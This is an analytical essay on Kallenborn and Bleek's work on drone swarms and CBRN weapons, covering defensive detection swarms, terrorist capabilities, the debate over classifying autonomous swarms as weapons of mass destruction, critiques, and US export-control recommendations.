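Kallenborn and Bleek also described how swarms could help defenders. Drones could look for hidden weapons facilities after a war, watch borders for smugglers and search cities for clouds of gas. After an attack, they could map the contaminated area for rescuers and help to clean it up. Kallenborn and Bleek thought these uses less significant than the offensive ones, because attacks were rare and it was uncertain whether engineers could build reliable detectors for drones to carry. The reported attacks in Ukraine weaken the first reason a little, although soldiers can recognize tear gas without a drone.

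A swarm could carry different types of sensor and use one to check another. Suppose that two detectors each give a false alarm in 5 per cent of searches and that their errors are independent. If commanders act only when both detectors respond, the false alarm rate falls to 0.25 per cent. But they would also miss more real releases, because two detectors that each catch 90 per cent would together catch only 81 per cent. False alarms would also fall by less if the same harmless smoke could trigger both detectors. A swarm has some advantage over fixed detectors because it can send another drone for a second look before anyone has to decide.

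Most work on detection still concerns individual vehicles. *Role of Uncrewed Vehicles in CBRN Defence* (Sedláčková et al., 2025), a working paper for the Joint CBRN Defence Centre of Excellence, describes how uncrewed vehicles can take samples, map contamination and decontaminate an area while people stay at a safe distance. According to the paper, small swarms are useful for reconnaissance because they can sense many places at once and survive the loss of some members. The paper also discusses practical limits, including the difficulty of sending sensor data back to the people who need it. It is a survey of capabilities and needs, so it cannot show how well a swarm would perform in a real emergency.

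At least one American project aims at a true swarm. Simpson (2024), in *Remote CBRN Detection Using Autonomous Drone Swarms*, reports that the Pentagon gave the engineering company Draper a contract worth up to $26 million for software that lets teams of drones and ground robots look for CBRN hazards together. The vehicles are supposed to divide up tasks, share maps and avoid collisions without constant instructions, and a human operator can overrule them. The basic contract covers two teams, each with two drones and one ground robot. Draper was due to deliver mature prototypes for government testing in 2026.

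If the system works as planned, it will easily meet Kallenborn and Bleek's definition. They had urged the Department of Homeland Security to fund this kind of research, which the Pentagon ended up funding. This small defensive project comes closer to a CBRN swarm than any documented attack in Ukraine.

### What terrorists want and what they can do

Kallenborn and Bleek expected terrorists to be interested in swarms as well, especially capable groups such as Islamic State, which had already shown interest in using drones for chemical and biological attacks. But the threat also depends on whether a group is able to carry out such an attack.

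In April 2019, two months after the War on the Rocks article, Kallenborn was more cautious in a talk at a nuclear security workshop. According to the slides, *Bombs, Drones, and Iridium* (2019), new technologies were "moderately reducing the barriers" to acquiring and delivering CBRN weapons. Major barriers remained, including cost, specialised equipment and tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people gain from experience and cannot easily learn from instructions. Terrorists still had the motivation, as Islamic State's chemical attacks and a ricin plot in Germany showed, but governments had weakened their organisations and many attackers now worked alone.

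In the slides, Kallenborn also listed drone attacks among the new ways to cause mass casualties and noted that their equipment was often easier to obtain than CBRN weapons. This counts against the fear of CBRN swarms, because on that view drones are partly a substitute for CBRN weapons. A group that could fly many armed drones could already kill large numbers of people, and adding a chemical or biological weapon would bring back the difficulties that the drones had let it avoid.

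Kallenborn, Bleek and Gary Ackerman, who studies how terrorists adopt new weapons, examined multi-drone terrorism at length in *A Plague of Locusts?* (online 2022, print 2023). The term covers any terrorist use of several drones at once, whether or not they form a swarm. They drew on research into terrorist innovation, suicide bombing, airpower and CBRN terrorism, and assessed the threat by considering terrorists' motivations and capabilities. They called their assessment preliminary, and it is theoretical because they had too few cases to test it.

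For a terrorist group, the attractions include mass casualties, precision, publicity and less risk to the attackers. Kallenborn and colleagues weighed these against the skill such an attack requires, the steep learning curve and the chance of failure. They thought jihadist and other Middle Eastern militants were the most likely users, and named Islamic State, Hezbollah, Hamas and the Houthis. A group might develop the technology itself, steal it, take it over by hacking or get it from a friendly state.

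In *Swarming Terror* (2022), a short summary of the study, Kallenborn, Ackerman and Bleek point out that anyone can order 50 drones online, but most terrorist cells have only a handful of members. They cite a 2008 estimate that a pilot's performance collapses beyond about four drones, so 50 drones would need 13 pilots. A swarm would need fewer, so a small group has to either recruit more people or master unfamiliar technology.

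The shortage of pilots matters less for drones programmed in advance, like those used against Russian bases in Syria in 2018, and commercial software has improved since 2008. But neither solves the other problem Kallenborn and colleagues identify, that affordable drones can't carry much. They ask why a terrorist would not simply use a truck bomb, as the Oklahoma City bombers did in 1995, and for many attackers that is still hard to answer.

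Later events have confirmed part of the study. *The ungoverned sky*, a policy brief for Australia's Lowy Institute (Paterson and Khalil, 2026), reports that Hamas used more than 100 modified commercial drones in its attack on Israel on 7 October 2023. Kallenborn and colleagues had named Hamas as a likely user the year before, although this was easy to predict because Hamas already flew drones. The attack shows what a group with territory, a large organisation and help from Iran can do with many drones, but not that the drones coordinated with one another.

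Paterson and Khalil find that violent plots involving drones by extremists in countries at peace have increased sharply over the past five years, and describe recent cases in Australia, Belgium, Britain and the United States. Most involved explosives or surveillance, and police stopped many of them before an attack. The brief's evidence for the trend is mainly individual cases, so it is hard to say how much of the increase reflects better detection. Paterson and Khalil do not expect domestic extremists to match the capabilities seen on the battlefield in Ukraine.

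Dass (2026), in *Persistent Threat of Drone-Enabled Lone Actor Terrorism*, reaches a similar view of people acting alone or in small cells. Most of their drone plots have failed, even though drones are easy to buy and Islamic State supporters circulate instructions online. Dass expects the panic from a successful attack to far exceed the physical damage, because commercial drones can carry so little. The comparison with a truck bomb doesn't account for attackers who mainly want attention and may therefore prefer a drone, even though it is less destructive.

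None of the recent plots that Paterson and Khalil or Dass describe involved a swarm or a chemical, biological or radiological weapon. The closest precedent is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with the nerve agent sarin in 1995. The cult had explored using a remote-controlled helicopter in its chemical and biological weapons programme, but did not use one in the subway attack.

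Ordinary armed drones are becoming more common, but this is poor evidence that CBRN swarms are getting closer. The two threats also call for different police work. *Swarming Terror* suggests watching for mass purchases of drones and for interest in software that controls several at once. Someone planning an attack with a single drone would show neither sign, and most of the recent domestic plots needed only one. Kallenborn and colleagues also list experiments with drones in general as a warning sign, which would identify more plotters but also flag a great many hobbyists.

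## How the article was cited, extended and disputed

Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) cite Kallenborn and Bleek's article in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* for the concern that drone swarms might deliver chemical, biological or radiological agents. They ask whether wars that do not pit great powers against each other could make catastrophic terrorism worse, and treat expected harm as the rate of attempts × the chance of success × the severity of a successful attack. They think swarm tactics could spread from war zones to armed groups. In their model, delivering such agents by swarm would greatly raise severity by changing the kind of attack terrorists could carry out.

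Kallenborn and Bleek assigned no probabilities, so the citation is evidence that specialists have raised the concern, not that such an attack is likely. Kempkey and colleagues consider an increase in severity unlikely for now, because the skills that have spread from war zones so far are conventional ones, such as piloting drones. They think it becomes a "realistic possibility" only as AI capabilities spread by the same routes. They warn that their ratings indicate the direction of a change, not its size. The passage does not use the article's nuclear claims.

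*Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (Clark, Mudrik and colleagues, 2026) cites the article for the engineering claim that better processors, communication and energy storage have made larger swarms more plausible. It cites Kallenborn's 2020 monograph for the definition of a swarm. Five of the paper's six authors work at the US Naval Postgraduate School, and the paper is not about CBRN weapons. The article is a slightly odd source for the engineering claim, since it is a policy article and did not measure technical progress.

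### Are swarms themselves weapons of mass destruction?

The main extension of the article is Kallenborn's monograph, which examines whether drone swarms could count as weapons of mass destruction (WMD). Kallenborn writes that the article did not analyze this question.

The term "weapon of mass destruction" (WMD) is hard to apply because people disagree about what it means. Seth Carus, in a study for the National Defense University, found that the US government alone used 20 definitions. Some list types of weapon, usually chemical, biological and nuclear, while others go by the amount of harm. Kallenborn rejects both approaches because a list offers no guidance on whether to add a new weapon, and a definition based only on harm would include the airliners hijacked on 11 September 2001. Kallenborn instead identifies three reasons people treat WMD as special: how much harm they do, the moral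 objections to them, and the unusual way they injure people.

Kallenborn argues that swarms can pass any threshold of harm because users can keep adding drones. A swarm of 10,000 heavily armed drones would count as a mass-casualty weapon by almost any definition. He concedes that swarms are less lethal than traditional WMD and that nobody had yet used one in a way that showed how much harm it could do.

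In a shorter version for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Kallenborn supports the claim about scale by citing the chipmaker Intel, which flew 100 drones at once in 2016 and 2,018 in 2018. But Intel also supplied the drones for the 2018 Olympic show, and those were not a true swarm, so the example is better evidence that more drones can be flown en masse than that true swarms can grow.

The argument would also apply to conventional bombing. An air force can add bombers to a raid until the deaths pass any threshold, and the bombing of Tokyo in March 1945 killed tens of thousands of people in one night. To classify swarms differently from bombing raids, Kallenborn has to count a whole swarm as one weapon but each bomb in a raid as a separate one. The communication between drones might justify this, but the same number of drones flown en masse without communicating could kill just as many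 people.

Larger swarms do not necessarily cause more harm, either. Clark and colleagues simulated swarms that fought each other, searched an area or chased scattering targets. Success depended on what they call "effective swarm size," which combines the number of drones with properties such as speed and weapon range. They note that adding drones can stop improving performance or even make it worse. They did not test the simulations against real drones, and none of the scenarios was an attack on civilians, so the results are only a reason for caution about assuming that more drones would do more harm.

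The moral test excludes most swarms, because Kallenborn sees no moral difference between a swarm whose targets are chosen by people and any other long-range munition. The exception is the armed, fully autonomous drone swarm (AFADS), which moves and selects targets without human control. Its software would have to distinguish a rifle from a rake, and recognise that a man with a rifle may be a farmer or that a soldier may be too badly wounded to be a lawful target. Kallenborn thought this was beyond the technology of the near future. *In Defense of 'WMD'* (Kallenborn 2020), published in War on the Rocks that July, adds a worry specific to swarms, that one drone could mistake civilian vehicles for military ones and pass the error to all the others.

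Kallenborn considers the roboticist Ronald Arkin's argument that robots may eventually distinguish soldiers from civilians better than people do. Arkin points out that robots do not panic and can hold their fire, since losing one kills nobody. Kallenborn replies that freedom from emotion helps only if a robot's judgement is already close to a human's, and that armies would still want to avoid losing expensive machines. But Kallenborn accepts that future software could solve the problem, in which case AFADS would no longer count as WMD on this test. Their classification therefore depends on the state of software, unlike that of nerve gas.

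Where and how an army uses the weapon also matters. South Korea has placed gun turrets that can select their own targets in the demilitarised zone, where there are few civilians to hit. Kallenborn argues that a weapon that can also move is much harder to confine. His example is an autonomous turret on the Antarctic ice, which threatens almost nobody unless it is fitted with wheels. The example gives good reason to worry about mobility, but it also shows that the danger depends partly on where commanders send the weapon.

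The line between human control and full autonomy is less clear than the monograph's argument requires. Verbruggen (2019), in *The Question of Swarms Control*, points out that an operator may formally approve a strike without meaningfully engaging in the decision, for example after losing track of the situation or trusting the machine too much. This is more likely with swarms because operators usually steer them as a group rather than drone by drone. A swarm with a human in charge could then be about as indiscriminate as an AFADS while remaining outside Kallenborn's category. Verbruggen's point about control still holds, although the prediction that operational military swarms were still a few decades away now looks wrong.

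Swarms fail the last test because an armed swarm normally uses bullets or explosives. Chemical, biological and nuclear weapons injure people through poison, disease or radiation, and defenders need special equipment against them. If a swarm carries a chemical weapon, the chemical is still what makes the attack unusual.

The results, as the monograph gives them, are as follows.

| Weapon | Can cause mass casualties | Inherently indiscriminate | Distinct method of action |
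|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Radiological weapons | No | Not assessed separately | Yes |
| Armed swarm with human control over targets | Yes, if large enough | No | No |
| AFADS | Yes, if large enough | Yes, for now | No |

Kallenborn concludes that drone swarms as a class are not WMD but that AFADS are. The monograph never says how many tests a weapon must pass, so this conclusion is a judgement and does not follow from the tests. One could defend it by arguing that how a weapon kills people is morally unimportant, but much of the policy on WMD exists because of how those weapons work. Gas masks, vaccines and radiation detectors are useless against a swarm that carries explosives, and Kallenborn accepts that organisations devoted to protective equipment would have no reason to take on AFADS.

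Landmines are a harder case for Kallenborn. They harm soldiers and children alike, and an army can lay enough of them to kill or maim thousands. If mass harm and a lack of discrimination were enough to make a weapon a WMD, a large minefield would be one, but governments have dealt with mines under separate treaties. Those two properties are good reasons to restrict AFADS, but governments can restrict them without calling them WMDs.

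A minimum size would also be necessary, since a fully autonomous swarm with one armed drone would technically be an AFADS. Kallenborn proposes a "swarm score" based on the number of armed drones and the weapons they carry, and in *In Defense of 'WMD'* uses 1,000 drones with small explosives as a rough minimum. He acknowledges that an adversary might respond by building a swarm of 999, but argues that the limit would still spare defenders from planning for a swarm of 10,000.

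### What swarms could and could not replace

In the second half of the monograph, Kallenborn assesses how well swarms would perform the jobs that states and terrorists have given to WMD. He considers a swarm's capacity for harm, the defences against it, its stealth and how long it can remain a threat. He concludes that swarms could be effective mass-casualty weapons against people without air defences. They would be poorly suited to assassination, because the victim would probably see them coming, and a single drone would be easier to hide. Their value for keeping an enemy out of an area would vary, since small drones soon run out of power.

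Kallenborn also finds drone swarms poor strategic deterrents because there are so many defences against them. Researchers at Bard College had counted 537 counter-drone systems on the market, though Kallenborn adds that some were still unproven or worked only against certain kinds of drone.

This finding is in tension with the claim about mass harm. One classic form of deterrence threatens an enemy's cities, which are full of the undefended civilians against whom Kallenborn expects swarms to work best. If defences make that threat unreliable, they also make mass casualties less certain. Both claims can hold if a state would have time to defend its cities against a known threat but could not protect every crowd from a surprise attack. Swarms would then be more useful for terror and massacre than for deterrence between states.

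### Carrying a weapon or being one

The original article's argument does not depend on the monograph's conclusion, because a swarm that carries a CBRN weapon is not the same as a swarm that counts as a WMD. Two human-controlled drones delivering a chemical weapon would be a CBRN swarm but not an armed, fully autonomous drone swarm (AFADS). An AFADS could consist of ten thousand autonomous drones carrying only explosives.

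The law also treats the two cases differently. The ban on chemical weapons applies whether the carrier is a shell, a drone or a swarm, so the drones do not need to be classified as WMD. Classifying AFADS as WMD, however, would bring them under the Seabed Treaty and the Outer Space Treaty, which prohibit states from placing nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction on the ocean floor or in space but do not define "weapons of mass destruction".

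In the Modern War Institute article, Kallenborn suggests that this could reduce the danger swarms pose to nuclear-armed submarines. The benefit looks small, because an unarmed swarm that located submarines and reported their positions would fall outside the category, even though it could do much of the damage to a state's second-strike capability. The Seabed Treaty also restricts only what states put on the seabed, so it would not stop armed drones from patrolling the water above.

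Later writing often drops these distinctions. The abstract of Kallenborn's handbook chapter *Swarming Drones* calls drone swarms "new weapons of mass destruction" without limiting the claim to armed, fully autonomous ones. *The weaponization of artificial intelligence*, a 2023 paper that cites Kallenborn for the argument, keeps that limit, but it adds a comparison between very large swarms and a small nuclear device and misdates the Perdix test by three years.

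### The dispute over worst cases

In August 2026, War on the Rocks published *Possible Is Not Plausible*, a broad criticism of how people write about CBRN weapons. Arnold and Mauroni (2026) argue that frightening scenarios about new technology have displaced evidence in American policy on these weapons. April Arnold has worked on US arms control for 15 years, and Al Mauroni on chemical and biological defence for 40.

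Arnold and Mauroni blame this partly on a loss of expertise. Congress ended an annual report on countering proliferation in 2013, the Pentagon closed an advisory committee in 2019, and a series of conferences that had brought technical and policy staff together ended after 2023. They also note that the Air Force centre that published Kallenborn's monograph closed in 2025. They argue that with fewer specialists to object, people from other fields can dominate the debate with hypothetical attacks while real ones get too little attention.

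Arnold and Mauroni are mainly concerned with claims about AI and biological weapons. They mention drone swarms once and do not name Kallenborn or Bleek, so their article is not a rebuttal of *Swarming Destruction*, but some of their criticism applies to it. Kallenborn and Bleek called even their futuristic scenarios plausible, but the War on the Rocks version does not explain how they separated the plausible from the merely possible. A rough calculation would have exposed the weakness of the 100,000-drone missile shield. However, Kallenborn and Bleek both specialised in CBRN weapons, so they were not the outsiders Arnold and Mauroni complain about.

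Arnold and Mauroni want policymakers to rely more on records of actual incidents. They regret that in 2024 the US government stopped funding a University of Maryland database on CBRN use by non-state groups, and suggest that private companies could pay for such work. Such records would improve the debate, but policymakers can't learn much from past incidents about a weapon that nobody has used, and if they waited for data on CBRN swarms, they would have none until an attack occurred. It seems better to write scenarios and then test their assumptions, which Arnold and Mauroni also recommend.

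Arnold and Mauroni's objection to the term WMD bears more directly on Kallenborn's work. They call the term a "floating signifier," meaning that people can attach it to almost anything, and object to classifying emerging technologies as WMD. Their clearest example is fentanyl, a synthetic opioid that President Trump declared a weapon of mass destruction in December 2025. Techdirt's *Trump Declares Fentanyl To Be A ‘Weapon Of Mass Destruction’* (2025) linked the declaration to American strikes on boats. Arnold and Mauroni likewise think the classification was meant only to justify controversial military operations.

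*In Defense of 'WMD'* appeared six years earlier but covers much of the same ground. Kallenborn concedes that the term is vague and that the Iraq War discredited it for many people, but argues that the alternatives are no better at grouping similar weapons together and give no reason to include or exclude a new one. "CBRN" puts a radiological device that might kill few people in the same group as a bomb that could destroy a city. In the monograph, Kallenborn adds that politicians could abuse the alternatives too. The case of fentanyl supports this point, since Arnold and Mauroni say people have also tried to classify it as a chemical weapon.

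Kallenborn argues that the public must care about chemical weapons in their own right, whereas critics had worried that the term "WMD" frightens people by lumping chemical weapons together with nuclear ones. His best evidence is a 2012 Washington Post poll on military intervention in Syria, which asked specifically about chemical weapons. Only 17 per cent of respondents supported intervention in general, but 63 per cent supported it if Syria used chemical weapons on its own people.

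The poll is weaker evidence than it looks. It included no version of the question using the term WMD, so it cannot show whether the label would have raised support further. It also measured opinion about a hypothetical attack, whereas after a real sarin attack near Damascus in August 2013, more Americans opposed air strikes than supported them in polls. If the words "chemical weapons" are enough to change opinion, the WMD label may add little, which undermines the case for extending it to swarms.

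Both sides also appeal to the treaties that mention WMD. Kallenborn sees the lack of a definition as an opportunity to cover new weapons. Arnold and Mauroni consider the obligations in those treaties a reason not to stretch the term, and they quote Carus's study, on which Kallenborn also relied, to argue that the negotiators had something definite in mind. However, a 1946 United Nations definition explicitly includes future weapons with comparable destructive effects. Kallenborn is therefore right that the category was never completely closed, although that definition makes destructive effect the standard and does not mention whether a weapon can discriminate.

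Kallenborn hopes that labelling swarms as WMD would give efforts to control them some of the success of WMD treaties. The great powers have joined those treaties, whereas China, Russia and the United States stayed out of the landmine treaty. But Kallenborn and Bleek had argued that chemical and biological weapons are marginal partly because they are unreliable. That unreliability may have made them easier for states to give up. If swarms prove useful in ordinary battles, the label is unlikely to persuade armies to give them up.

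### What the authors wanted the US government to do

In the War on the Rocks version of the article, Kallenborn and Bleek made recommendations to five parts of the US government:

- The Commerce Department should restrict exports of drones that can swarm and of related technology, especially technology that could improve the delivery of chemical and biological weapons.
- The Defense Department should extend its swarm research to CBRN uses and study how adversaries might use swarms.
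- The Department of Homeland Security should fund research on swarms that detect contamination and clean it up.
- The State Department should examine whether existing treaties are enough to discourage proliferation, and how the Missile Technology Control Regime should treat swarms.
- The intelligence agencies should collect information on foreign interest in swarms, particularly in China.

The recommendations on research and intelligence are sensible even if CBRN swarms never appear, because that work would help the government find out how serious the threat is. The Pentagon's contract with Draper already covers some of the detection work.

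Export controls are harder to design. A swarm differs from other groups of drones largely in its software, and the drones themselves may be ordinary commercial models also used for filming or farming. American rules would do little about drones made in China, which dominates the consumer market. In 2020, Kallenborn noted that open-source software could already control several drones at once, though not necessarily as a true swarm. Export rules could still slow the spread of advanced military systems, which are difficult to build and have fewer civilian uses.

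Swarms are also difficult to control under the Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary arrangement in which member governments restrict exports of missiles and drones, mainly according to each vehicle's range and payload. A swarm may consist of many small drones that each fall well below the limits. Governments could count the combined payload instead, but a buyer could place several small orders or add drones after delivery. Restricting the software that coordinates the drones would avoid this problem, but inspectors would need to examine the code.
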